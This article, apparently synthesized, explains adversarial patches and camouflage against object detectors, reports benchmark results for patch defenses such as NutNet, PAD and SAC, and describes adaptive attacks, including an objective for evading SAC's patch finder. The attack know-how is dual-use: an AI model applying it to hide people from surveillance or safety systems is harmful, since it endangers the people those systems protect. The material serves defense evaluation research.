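# Adaptive evaluation of adversarial patch defenses for object detectors

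## Patches, camouflage and the defenses against them

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class label such as "person" or "truck" and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, self-driving cars and drones use such models. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, confined to a limited area, that is optimized to make a detector err wherever it appears on or near an object. Adversarial camouflage is an optimized pattern that covers most of an object's surface, for example as clothing or vehicle paint. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't there. Researchers have proposed many defenses and disagree about them largely because they disagree about how to test them. A defense that stops patterns made before it existed may do little against a pattern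 designed to defeat it.

### From an image to scored boxes

YOLOv2, an older detector, is a simple example. It reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and proposes five boxes at each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*). Each box has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object) and one score per class. An image of 416 by 416 pixels, a common size in patch research, yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Other detectors work in two stages. In Faster R-CNN, which Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) defend in *Segment and Complete*, a first network proposes regions that might hold an object, and a second network assigns each region a class and adjusts its box.

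A detector usually produces several candidate boxes for the same person. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which *YOLO26* (2026) describes as keeping the box with the highest confidence and setting to zero the score of every other box that overlaps it beyond a threshold. YOLO26 itself, a detector built for small processors, skips this step. The operator then discards any box below a chosen confidence. A hiding attack therefore has to push every candidate box on the person below that confidence, since one remaining box is enough for a detection.

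Test teams measure overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. A 50-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33. A detection counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5 or higher, according to *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024).

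Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false alarms in one score from 0 to 100. The tester ranks all boxes by confidence and goes down the list, noting at each step the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Many papers report mAP, the mean over all classes. Suppose a test set has four images with one person in each, the detector also outputs one false box, and every correct box has an IoU above 0.5:

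| Box | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Person B | 0.90 | no box |
| False box | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Person C | 0.60 | no box |
| Person D | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Without the patch, precision is 1 until the detector has found half the people. After the false box, it is 3/4 at person C and 4/5 at person D. The usual rule replaces each precision with the highest precision at that recall or above, so the second half of the curve counts as 0.8 and AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, or 90. With the patch, the false box ranks first, precision never rises above 2/3, and half the people are never detected, so AP is 33. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a common variant that averages the curve at 11 evenly spaced recall levels. Under that rule, the same boxes give APs of 91 and 36, so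 AP figures from two test reports are comparable only if both teams used the same rule.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images in which the attack achieves its aim. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, count a hiding attack as successful when no person box with confidence above 0.5 has an IoU above 0.5 with the person. The patch in the table therefore succeeds on persons B, C and D, an ASR of 75%. But person D scored only 0.40 in plain clothes, which would already have counted as a success. An ASR therefore needs a control figure from the same people without the pattern. AP errs in the opposite direction here, because it credits the detector with person D's box at 0.30, which an operator using a threshold of 0.5 would never see.

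Both scores treat each image separately. On a quadrotor drone, an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the detector may process about 30 frames a second and pass its detections to a tracker, and a person missed in one frame may be detected in the next.

### How an attacker makes a patch

To train a detector, engineers adjust the model's weights until its boxes are right. To make a patch, an attacker freezes the weights and adjusts the pattern until the boxes are wrong. Thys and colleagues started from random pixels, pasted the pattern onto photographs of people, ran the detector and measured how confident it remained. They then computed the gradient, which gives for every pixel of the pattern the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the score, moved the pixels accordingly and repeated. This takes white-box access: full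 knowledge of the model's weights and code, and of the defense if there is one. In general form the attacker looks for the pattern P that minimizes

E[ C(A(x, P, t)) ] + β · TV(P) + α · NPS(P)

Here x is an image, t a random transformation of the pattern, A the operation that pastes the transformed pattern into the image, and C the detector's highest confidence in any box. E is the average over many images and transformations, and α and β weight the two penalties. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, use nearly the same expression, without the printability term, for the 94 patches in their benchmark.

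The choice of C matters a lot. Thys and colleagues tried three versions on pedestrian photographs and measured recall at a fixed confidence threshold. Minimizing only the "person" class score left recall at 77.58%, minimizing the product of class score and objectness reduced it to 39.31%, and minimizing objectness alone reduced it to 26.46%. Patterns built on the class score tended to drift towards another class, in one case a teddy bear, which made them less likely to work on models trained without that class. A control square of random noise left recall at 87.14%, so part of the loss does not come from optimization. Recall on clean images was 100% only because the reference boxes came from the same detector.

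Total variation (TV) is the smoothness penalty. It adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages fine speckle that a printer or a distant camera would blur anyway. The non-printability score (NPS) adds up the distance from each pixel's color to the nearest printable color. Neither term makes a patch more effective on a screen, but attackers accept a somewhat weaker digital pattern to get one that survives printing. A digital result obtained without these terms is therefore a poor guide to how a patch will perform on cloth or cardboard.

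This averaging over transformations is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Earlier adversarial images often stopped working once the camera moved or the light changed. They simulated such changes during the optimization and looked for a pattern that works on average across them. For three-dimensional objects, they treated rendering as one more transformation, and they also modeled camera noise and printer color errors. They then 3D-printed a turtle whose surface they had optimized for the label "rifle". In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, an image classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, a turtle twice and something else 16 times. The attack worked less well on a baseball optimized for the label "espresso", which the classifier labeled an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times.

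A pattern of this kind is not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions its maker simulated, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object's appearance. Thys and colleagues always centered the pattern on the person during optimization, and most of their failures were images in which it was off center. A field test at distances or angles the maker never simulated can therefore make a weak defense look strong.

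### From a sticker to clothing and vehicles

Work on adversarial patches began with image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimized a sticker to make classifiers output "toaster". One classifier labeled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was on the table. Earlier attacks made slight changes to a particular image, whereas anyone could print this sticker and it worked in scenes its makers had never seen. It was less effective against a phone application whose model they had not used, and had some effect there only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had not included a printability term.

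A patch can disrupt detection throughout an image, although they also expected a detector to box the sticker as a toaster and handle the rest of the scene normally. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes a patch that can lie anywhere in an image and suppress the detection of everything in it. In digital tests, it reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.70 to 0.02. Liu and colleagues explain that detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, so a small disturbed region can change the model's internal signals far away from it.

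Early physical attacks on detectors concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike. People vary in appearance, but in 2019 Thys and colleagues made a single board, about 40 cm square, that hid people in general from a detector. Their physical-world evidence is video footage without a count of trials, and the pattern transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

A board is also conspicuous and works mainly from the front. Researchers next put patterns on T-shirts and then on whole outfits. Universal Physical Camouflage, one attack in the survey, used separate patches for the face, arms and legs. Zhang and colleagues describe two further steps, both by Hu and colleagues. In 2022, Hu's group designed a repeating pattern, so that a camera at any angle catches enough of it, and had the printed cloth tailored into clothes. In 2023, the group optimized the texture on a rendered three-dimensional person,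 simulated the fabric stretching, and constrained the result to resemble ordinary camouflage.

Vehicle camouflage builds on the method used for the turtle. The attacker renders a vehicle from many viewpoints and traces the detector's confidence back through the rendering to the paint. This is feasible because, for a given pose and lighting, each pixel of a simple rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the texture. *DePatch* (2024) cites a 2022 method by Suryanto and colleagues that uses a neural network for the rendering step. Vehicles are harder to test than shirts because few laboratories can repaint one for every trial.

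### Ways to defend a detector

The largest group of defenses tries to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. Local Gradient Smoothing damps regions where pixel values change sharply. Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, meaning unpredictable texture, and paints them over with plausible background. Others compare the image with what a generative model would produce and treat the discrepancy as the patch. Segment and Complete (Liu et al.) trains a second network to mark suspicious pixels, extends the marks to a full square and blanks it out. These methods don't change the detector, so they are easy to add to an existing system. All of them rely on the patch differing recognizably from ordinary scenery, and several also rely on it being compact, which patterned clothing is not.

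Another group of defenses changes the detector itself. In adversarial training, engineers train the model on attacked images until it handles them correctly. Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method designed to protect detectors from physical attacks, so they used models trained against faint noise spread over the whole image. Feature filters modify the model's internal signals. Feature Norm Clip, for instance, caps their magnitude because patches tend to produce abnormally large ones. A few defenses fit more than one group. Ad-YOLO retrains the detector with "patch" as an additional class, and the Universal Defensive Frame trains a border around the image together with attacking patches.

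Certified defenses come with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, such as one patch of a given size, can succeed on a given image. DetectorGuard, one of the first for detectors, offers this guarantee against hiding attacks by raising an alarm, but it does not restore the missing box. All the other defenses above are empirical, supported only by tests against particular attacks. An empirical defense can still include a guarantee about one of its steps. Liu and colleagues prove that their completed mask covers the entire patch if the first network marks the patch accurately enough. An attacker can target that network, so the proof does not extend to the whole defense.

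### What makes an attack adaptive

A fixed patch is optimized without regard to the defense under test. Its maker usually had full access to the undefended detector, and many papers call the result a white-box attack. Zheng and colleagues use "white-box" for the patches in their dataset and call the setting worst-case, but it is the worst case only for the undefended detector. They test adaptive attacks separately. A transfer attack takes a pattern optimized on one model and uses it against another. An adversary without a copy of the deployed system would have to attempt this kind of attack.

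*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, the statement of what the attacker may know and do. If the developers then modify the defense, the evaluation has to start again. When Liu and colleagues test a find-and-remove defense, the attacker optimizes against the detector alone in the non-adaptive tests and against the entire pipeline, including the patch finder, in the adaptive tests.

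Optimizing against the entire pipeline can fail because of gradient masking, in which a defense appears robust because it blocks the gradients attackers use. For example, a defense might round every pixel value to the nearest quarter before the image enters the model. A pixel at 0.62 then becomes 0.5, and so does a pixel at 0.621. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's optimizer has no direction to follow and the pattern stays close to the noise it started from. But successful patterns still exist, and the attacker can still change what the model receives, since a pixel at 0.63 rounds to 0.75.

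An attacker can get around a step that has no gradient by using a surrogate gradient, a usable approximation of the missing one. A rounded image resembles the original, so the attacker applies the rounding as usual when computing the model's output, but treats it as having changed nothing when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this for rounding and JPEG compression, two of five image transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed as a defense. For randomized transformations, they averaged over the defense's random choices, which is another use of expectation over transformation. Guo and colleagues had reported accuracy above 60% under attack for their strongest versions, but these new attacks reduced it to zero. Seven of the nine defenses in the 2018 case study relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

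They also listed warning signs to look for in other people's results: gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, random search succeeds where optimization fails, or allowing larger perturbations doesn't make more attacks succeed. For patches, a reported result is suspect if a patch made for another model beats one optimized on the defended detector, or if enlarging the patch makes no difference.

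Developers took the criticism seriously, but their evaluations were still inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented every one without new techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The developers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense without refitting it, or had optimized a quantity that could reach its optimum without the attack succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tuned to each defense.

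Both of these studies concern classifiers, mostly under faint changes to the whole image, so their success rates don't directly measure the threat from printed patches. The techniques still work against patch defenses. Liu and colleagues used surrogate gradients to attack JPEG compression, Local Gradient Smoothing and their own thresholding step. Athalye and colleagues also point out that one working attack refutes a defense, while a failed attack may only show that the attacker did not try hard enough. This applies to patch defenses too, so the robustness that developers measure in an adaptive test of their own defense is best read as an upper limit.

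The word "adaptive" can also mislead, because some papers apply it to a patch only because its size or position changes, for instance when it scales with the person's box. Nearly every person patch scales this way, including the one from 2019, and scaling implies no knowledge of any defense. Zhang and colleagues distinguish changes in size from optimization against a defense. They set the patch's edge in proportion to the diagonal of the person's box, enlarge it in steps up to 1.5 times the usual size, and at each size test one pattern optimized on the undefended detector and another optimized on the defended one. Only the second pattern is an adaptive attack in the 2018 sense, so readers of a test report need to find out which model the team optimized against.

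## Benchmarks with patches made before the defense

Most published scores for patch defenses come from fixed patches, and the largest set of such scores is the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. It covers 11 defenses, 13 attacks and 11 detectors, with 94 types of patch in 94,000 images. For the hiding attacks, the team took 1,000 photographs of people from two public collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO, scaled them to 416 by 416 pixels and digitally pasted a patch onto every labeled person. The team optimized each patch against the undefended detector, without trying to avoid the features that a particular defense searches for. Only eight of the 13 attacks cover all 11 detectors, according to the supplement, and those eight are variants of just five methods, including the 2019 attack by Thys and colleagues. The other five attacks contribute six patches in total.

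### Protection, clean images and speed

The table gives person AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the nine empirical defenses. "Lowest AP" is the worst result for any single attack on any single detector. The team tested two certified defenses separately.

| Defense | What it searches for | Mean AP | Lowest AP | AP without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | Blocks that a network trained on clean scenes cannot reconstruct | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
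| PAD | Regions that don't fit their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training set | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | "Patch" as an additional object class | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| Segment and Complete (SAC) | Pixels like those of its training patches | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
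| Jedi | Unpredictable texture | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | Abnormally strong internal signals | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | Discrepancies with an image generator's output | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The patches lowered the detectors' AP by about 62 points on average. NutNet recovered roughly three quarters of that loss and SAC about half. PAD nearly equaled NutNet on average, but its worst case was 15 points lower. That worst case was on CenterNet, while on RetinaNet PAD never fell below 79.37. Because the average over 11 detectors may be far off for any one of them, a buyer who will use a single detector can learn more from the results for that detector.

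The patches reduced YOLOv7's AP only to 65.14, the highest result for any undefended detector. Its AP was lower with NutNet (63.66) and DIFFender (56.53), probably because these defenses also blank out harmless parts of the scene. On images without patches, NutNet lowered YOLOv7's AP by more than 8 points, compared with 3 on average. SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard barely reduced AP on clean images.

Some scores are for modified versions of the defenses. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so the team rebuilt part of it from the paper, which may partly explain its low rank. The team also replaced the smoothing step in Local Gradient Smoothing with the patch filling it used elsewhere, because most current patches are already smooth.

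PAD took about 30 seconds per image, so it would need about 15 minutes to process one second of drone video at 30 frames per second. The large general-purpose segmentation model it relies on probably accounts for most of that time. SAC was the fastest defense, and NutNet was also among the faster ones. NutNet and PAD have the highest mean AP and are less than half a point apart, so NutNet's speed makes it the stronger candidate for live video.

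### Locating the patch is a poor measure of protection

Developers often score a defense by how accurately it locates patches. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average improvement of 60.24% in patch AP over earlier methods on naturalistic patches, which resemble ordinary pictures. NAPGuard also located patches most accurately in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate, even though its masks were only average in accuracy.

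The discrepancy is clearest when two defenses locate patches about equally well. Against T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, PAD's masks had an IoU of 24% with the true patches and SAC's had 21%, but person AP was 73.55 with PAD and 48.79 with SAC. PAD tends to mark background as well as the patch, whereas SAC draws smaller masks. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 3,000 pixels of wall removes the attack, while a mask that covers only 250 pixels of the patch leaves three quarters of the pattern in place, yet both have an IoU of 25%.

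Larger patches were easier to locate, but person AP after the defense was lower with larger patches, possibly because blanking out a large patch also removes much of the person. How a defense fills the masked area mattered little. Black worked somewhat better than gray, and slow methods that repaint the background had no consistent advantage.

The same benchmark includes a small test of appearing attacks, in which one patch, optimized on YOLOv2 to be detected as a person, was pasted into scenes without people. PAD and NutNet eliminated the false detections on all six detectors tested. Ad-YOLO barely helped on YOLOv2 and made the other five detectors slightly worse, because it classified the patch as a person instead of a patch. Evidence from one patch is limited, but it shows that protection against hiding attacks doesn't guarantee protection against appearing attacks.

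### Naturalistic patches

A plain adversarial patch is a garish abstract pattern. To make a naturalistic one, the attacker searches an image generator's output for a picture that looks ordinary but still disrupts the detector. Zheng and colleagues tested two naturalistic patches that look like dogs, GNAP from a generative adversarial network and DM-NAP from a diffusion model.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
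|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (abstract) | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 79.21 | 68.03 |
| AdvPatch (abstract) | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 74.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP (dog) | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 81.26 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP (dog) | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 74.01 | 81.32 |

SAC gave no useful protection against either dog patch. NutNet improved AP by 7 points against GNAP, compared with 31 against T-SEA, partly because GNAP left AP at 73 and so there was less to recover. But if the ceiling is about 93, NutNet recovered a little over a third of the loss from GNAP and more than half of the loss from T-SEA, so the dog patches are also proportionally harder to remove. They are still the weaker attack, since even with NutNet in place, a person wearing the GNAP dog was easier to detect than one wearing the T-SEA pattern. Requiring a patch to look natural evidently makes it much less effective against an undefended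 detector.

Researchers disagree about why defenses miss naturalistic patches. Wu and colleagues assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its fine detail (high spatial frequencies), and that a naturalistic patch's fine detail resembles its surroundings. They therefore added sharpened images to NAPGuard's training, because patch and background have more similar fine detail in these images. Zheng and colleagues compared naturalistic and abstract patches and found little difference at high frequencies. They propose that defenses miss patches that are statistically unlike the ones they were trained on. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a neural network extracts from them. Among patches made for Faster R-CNN, the abstract sets were 57 to 75 from each other and 149 to 173 from the dog patches.

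One exception in the data supports the second explanation. The repeating texture that Hu and colleagues designed in 2022 is abstract, but the version made for YOLOv2 is statistically far from the other abstract patches. NAPGuard did worse against it (47.48 AP) than against the DM-NAP dog (55.92) or the T-SEA pattern (72.87). An unfamiliar patch can therefore get past a trained defense without looking natural.

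### Patches and scenes outside the training set

AdvCloak, a rectangular patch whose makers simulated the bending of cloth, is the most extreme case. Zheng and colleagues measured a person AP of 4.17 against it with SAC in place. The lowest score for SAC in the main results is 20.62, so the minimums reported there evidently exclude AdvCloak. They therefore understate how badly a defense can do even against existing patches.

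The team then retrained SAC on its own dataset, which did not include AdvCloak, and AP on AdvCloak rose to 71.29. On a T-shirt pattern that was also absent from the training data, AP rose from 34.27 to 64.47. Retraining helped NAPGuard by about 21 points on each pattern. Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on AdvCloak and ended at 22.36, so more varied training data doesn't help every defense much. Both test patterns date from 2020 and attack the same family of YOLO detectors as much of the training data, so they are not very new even though SAC had not trained on them.

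PAD needs no training on patches, and NutNet learns only from clean images. They had the best scores on AdvCloak without retraining, 59.04 for PAD and 64.14 for NutNet. A defense trained on particular patches seldom interferes with clean images but can miss unfamiliar patterns, while one that looks for anything unusual tends to catch more of those patterns and interfere with clean images more often. PAD loses 1 point of AP on clean images and NutNet loses 3, which seems acceptable where attacks are expected. However, DIFFender and Local Gradient Smoothing lose more AP on clean images and still scored about 30 or less on AdvCloak.

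GAP, the dataset that Wu and colleagues released with NAPGuard, has 9,266 images, a tenth as many as the newer collection. It contains 25 patches, 15 of them naturalistic, from eight methods. Its test images are sorted into three levels by how poorly a baseline patch finder generalizes to them. Despite GAP's smaller size, retraining SAC on it gave Zheng and colleagues most of the improvement they got from their own data, raising SAC's AP on AdvCloak to 63.19. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a patch finder that outperformed NAPGuard on GAP's two harder levels. GAP is less suited to measuring false alarms because, as that paper notes, it has only a few images without patches.

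NAPGuard may also have had an advantage in the larger benchmark because its training set, GAP, draws on the same two photo collections and shares seven of its eight attack methods with the newer dataset. Results on other photographs suggest that familiarity matters. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard located patches with an AP of 99.46 on INRIA images but only 43 to 58 on four other image sets. On high-resolution images, NAPGuard often drew its boxes too small or missed the patch, and PAD sometimes marked buildings behind pedestrians instead. The paper attributes this to small objects. These scores measure how well the defense locates patches, so the loss in person AP could be smaller, but INRIA scores are not a reliable guide for a military camera that sees people at long range.

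### Photographed patches and ready-made patches

The earliest of these datasets, APRICOT, is the only one that consists of photographs of printed patches. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at MITRE, a US research organization, printed 60 patches and gave them to 20 volunteers, who took 1,011 phone pictures in public places. Each patch is an appearing attack, meant to make a detector report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a person. Patches optimized for Faster R-CNN caused the intended detection in 50% of digital images and 17% of photographs. The drop reflects patch size as well as printing and photography, since the digital patches filled 5 to 25% of the picture and the photographed ones typically about 2%.

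Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches, using digitally pasted examples, and it reached an AP of 94.3 on the photographs. A control version trained on squares and circles of random noise, with no adversarial content, reached 93.6. Both versions had apparently learned to spot colorful, highly textured shapes. They warned that an attacker could probably evade such a detector by optimizing against it or by using more natural colors and textures. The dog patches have since borne out the warning about natural appearance. APRICOT is also poor training data for defenses against adversarial clothing. After Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on it, AP on AdvCloak fell from 52.21 to 43.85.

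Fixed patches remain in use in 2026. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took ten published patches and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contains one. The best combination was about 99% accurate on patches from its training set. On unfamiliar patches, the best average was 80% for COCO photographs and 77% for ImageNet ones. They caution that the accuracy on familiar patches "can provide a false sense of security". Their study doesn't test a defended detector, and its patches are a mild threat to detectors because they were optimized against image classifiers. YOLOv8 lost about 3 points of mAP to the patches alone. It lost 21 with patches and image noise together, but without a result for noise alone, it is unclear how much the patches contributed.

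### Fixed patches as a screening test

This kind of benchmark is best used to reject defenses. A buyer doesn't need a harder test for a method that fails against patterns that weren't designed to beat it, removes people from clean images, or runs too slowly for the camera. Covering many detectors and patterns also takes the least work this way, because the same patches can be used to test every defense. Making new patches for each defense multiplies the work, and few teams would do it for nine defenses on 11 detectors.

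High scores are harder to interpret, and will become even harder to interpret now that the new dataset is public and includes a training portion. Developers can improve their results by training on its patches without making their defenses any harder to beat deliberately. The ranking also may not hold against an attacker who knows the defense, because that attacker needs only one patch that works and can search for it with the defense running.

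## Adaptive attacks on defenses that find and remove the patch

To beat a defense that finds the patch and blanks it out, an attacker needs a pattern that makes the detector miss the person and also stays out of the defense's mask, the set of pixels the defense removes. An adaptive attacker includes both requirements in the objective. Zheng and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on all nine empirical defenses in their benchmark. For five of the defenses, they reused adaptive attacks described in the original papers, and they designed new attacks for the other four.

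| Defense | Who designed the adaptive attack | Verdict in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete (SAC) | SAC's developers | Easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO | Zheng and colleagues | Weakened |
| NAPGuard | Zheng and colleagues | Weakened |
| Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) | Zheng and colleagues | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Jedi's developers | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Zmask's developers | Relatively robust |
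| NutNet | NutNet's developers | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | DIFFender's developers | Less affected than NutNet |
| PAD | Zheng and colleagues | Largely unaffected |

These verdicts are based on how much protection each defense lost compared with fixed patches, not on how much remained. Zmask is rated relatively robust, but a fixed patch had already lowered person AP with Zmask to 6.43 in the worst case. An attacker who knows the defense can still use such a patch, so a fair score is the lowest AP that any fixed or adaptive attack achieves.

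The verdicts also depend on how strong the attacks are. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often test their own defenses with weak attacks, and a re-test that reuses those attacks has the same weakness. A stronger attack could therefore overturn a verdict of "relatively robust", but not one of "easily bypassed".

### Filters with fixed rules

LGS detects sharp changes between pixels, so Zheng and colleagues added a reward for smoothness to the attack objective. The attacker gives up little by doing this, because most patches are already optimized with a smoothness penalty. Liu and colleagues had attacked LGS using a surrogate gradient. The table gives their mAP results for patches of 100 by 100 pixels on everyday photographs from COCO and overhead images from xView.

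| Defense | COCO, no patch | COCO, fixed | COCO, adaptive | Overhead, fixed | Overhead, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| LGS | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

LGS raised mAP on COCO by about 21 points against fixed patches. The gain against adaptive patches was only 1.5 points on COCO and 0.1 on overhead images. LGS also lowers mAP on clean photographs by more than 6 points, so it does more harm than good against an informed attacker. *DetectorGuard* (2021) had already listed it among the defenses that fail once the attacker knows about them. Liu and colleagues made both the fixed and the adaptive patches separately for each image and position. Both therefore had the same advantage over a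 single printed pattern that must work everywhere, so that advantage doesn't explain the drop.

In another case, from DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) program for US defense research, outside testers did better than the developers. *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) combined three filters. One blacks out rectangular areas full of fine detail, unless a depth map shows real edges there. Another blacks out pixels whose surroundings contain many strongly saturated hues. The last replaces colors that hardly ever occur in ordinary images with the nearest common color.

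Feng and colleagues tested the filters on scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The images, depth maps and Faster R-CNN detector all came from Armory, the test software used in GARD. Liu and colleagues, whose work GARD also funded, took their detector for overhead images from Armory too. Shared software like this lets an outside team attack exactly the model that the developers tested.

| Filters | Patch | mAP | False boxes per image | Real objects found |
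|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 44.67 | 0.81 | 52.74% |
| No | Fixed | 19.33 | 7.2 | 51.64% |
| Yes | Fixed | 44.33 | 0.89 | 53.39% |
| Yes | Adaptive, by the developers | 43.33 | 1.3 | 52.71% |
| Yes | Adaptive, by the GARD evaluators | 38.00 | 3.3 | 52.74% |

The evaluators' patch was gray, so the two color filters had nothing to remove. A white cross divided it, presumably to break up the solid rectangle that the detail filter searches for. This patch still did only about a quarter of the damage that the fixed patch did to the undefended detector, so the filters had some effect.

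Oddly, the developers' own attack did worse. It could use muted colors as well as grays and could give the cross any value, so it could produce nearly every pattern available to the evaluators. A search over a wider range of patterns should do at least as well as a narrower one. If it does worse, the optimizer is failing to find patterns that exist, which also happens under gradient masking. With only the detail filter in place, the developers' attack reduced mAP to 18.33, slightly below the figure for the undefended detector. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that better attacks might exist, for instance if the attacker wrote the filters into the objective instead of correcting the pattern after every step.

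The GARD result mainly reflects false alarms. The undefended detector found about 52% of the real objects with or without the patch, and mAP fell because false boxes rose from under one per image to seven. A score of 38.00 therefore gives little information about whether the filters would stop a patch made to hide a person.

Jedi and Zmask also apply fixed rules, but to properties that are harder for an attacker to give up. Jedi measures entropy, which is 8 bits for a region with 256 equally common gray levels and 2 bits for a region with four. Zmask measures how far the detector's internal signals rise above their normal range. If a signal averages 2 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 5 is six standard deviations above the mean, and Zmask marks the pixels responsible.

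Zheng and colleagues argue that both properties are part of what makes a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. This is plausible for Zmask in particular, since a small patch probably has to produce strong signals to outweigh the evidence from the rest of the person. However, the re-test used attacks designed by the defenses' own developers, and an attack with a different objective might find a better compromise. Running the adaptive pattern with the defense switched off is a simple way to check the argument. If the pattern no longer hides anyone, the attacker did have to trade hiding people against evading the defense, at least with that optimizer. If it still hides people from the undefended detector but the defense catches it, the attacker has not yet managed to evade the defense, and more effort may succeed.

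### Trained patch finders

SAC replaces the fixed rule with a trained network, the patch finder, which gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks the pixels above 0.5. A completion step then compares the marks with squares of several sizes. The mismatch is the number of pixels on which the marks and a square disagree, divided by the square's area. SAC starts with a mismatch tolerance of 0.1 and raises it step by step until at least one square matches. It then blacks out all matching squares and runs the detector on the result.

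Suppose the finder marks 7,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 patch, plus 500 pixels outside it. The two disagree on 3,500 pixels, so the mismatch is 0.35. No square matches at a tolerance of 0.1, but the full patch matches at the next tolerance, 0.37, so SAC removes all of it. If the finder instead marks one compact cluster of 500 pixels inside the patch, the mismatch with the full patch is 0.95, but a square of 25 by 25 pixels around the cluster has a mismatch of 0.2. The search stops at that square, and most of the patch remains visible. SAC's coverage proof doesn't apply to errors this large, so an adaptive attacker targets the finder.

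One way to do this is to add the finder's output to the usual objective:

J(P) = C(A(x, P, t)) + λ · m(A(x, P, t))

The symbols A, x, P and t mean the same as before, and C is the detector's confidence with the pattern visible. The new term m is the finder's average probability over the pixels of the pattern, and λ sets how much it counts. The attacker minimizes the average of J over many images and transformations. These invented values, with λ = 1, show how the two terms interact:

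| Pattern | C | m | J | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | SAC removes the patch and the detector finds the person |
| Plain gray square | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | SAC leaves the square and the detector finds the person |
| Adaptive patch | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | SAC leaves the patch and the detector misses the person |

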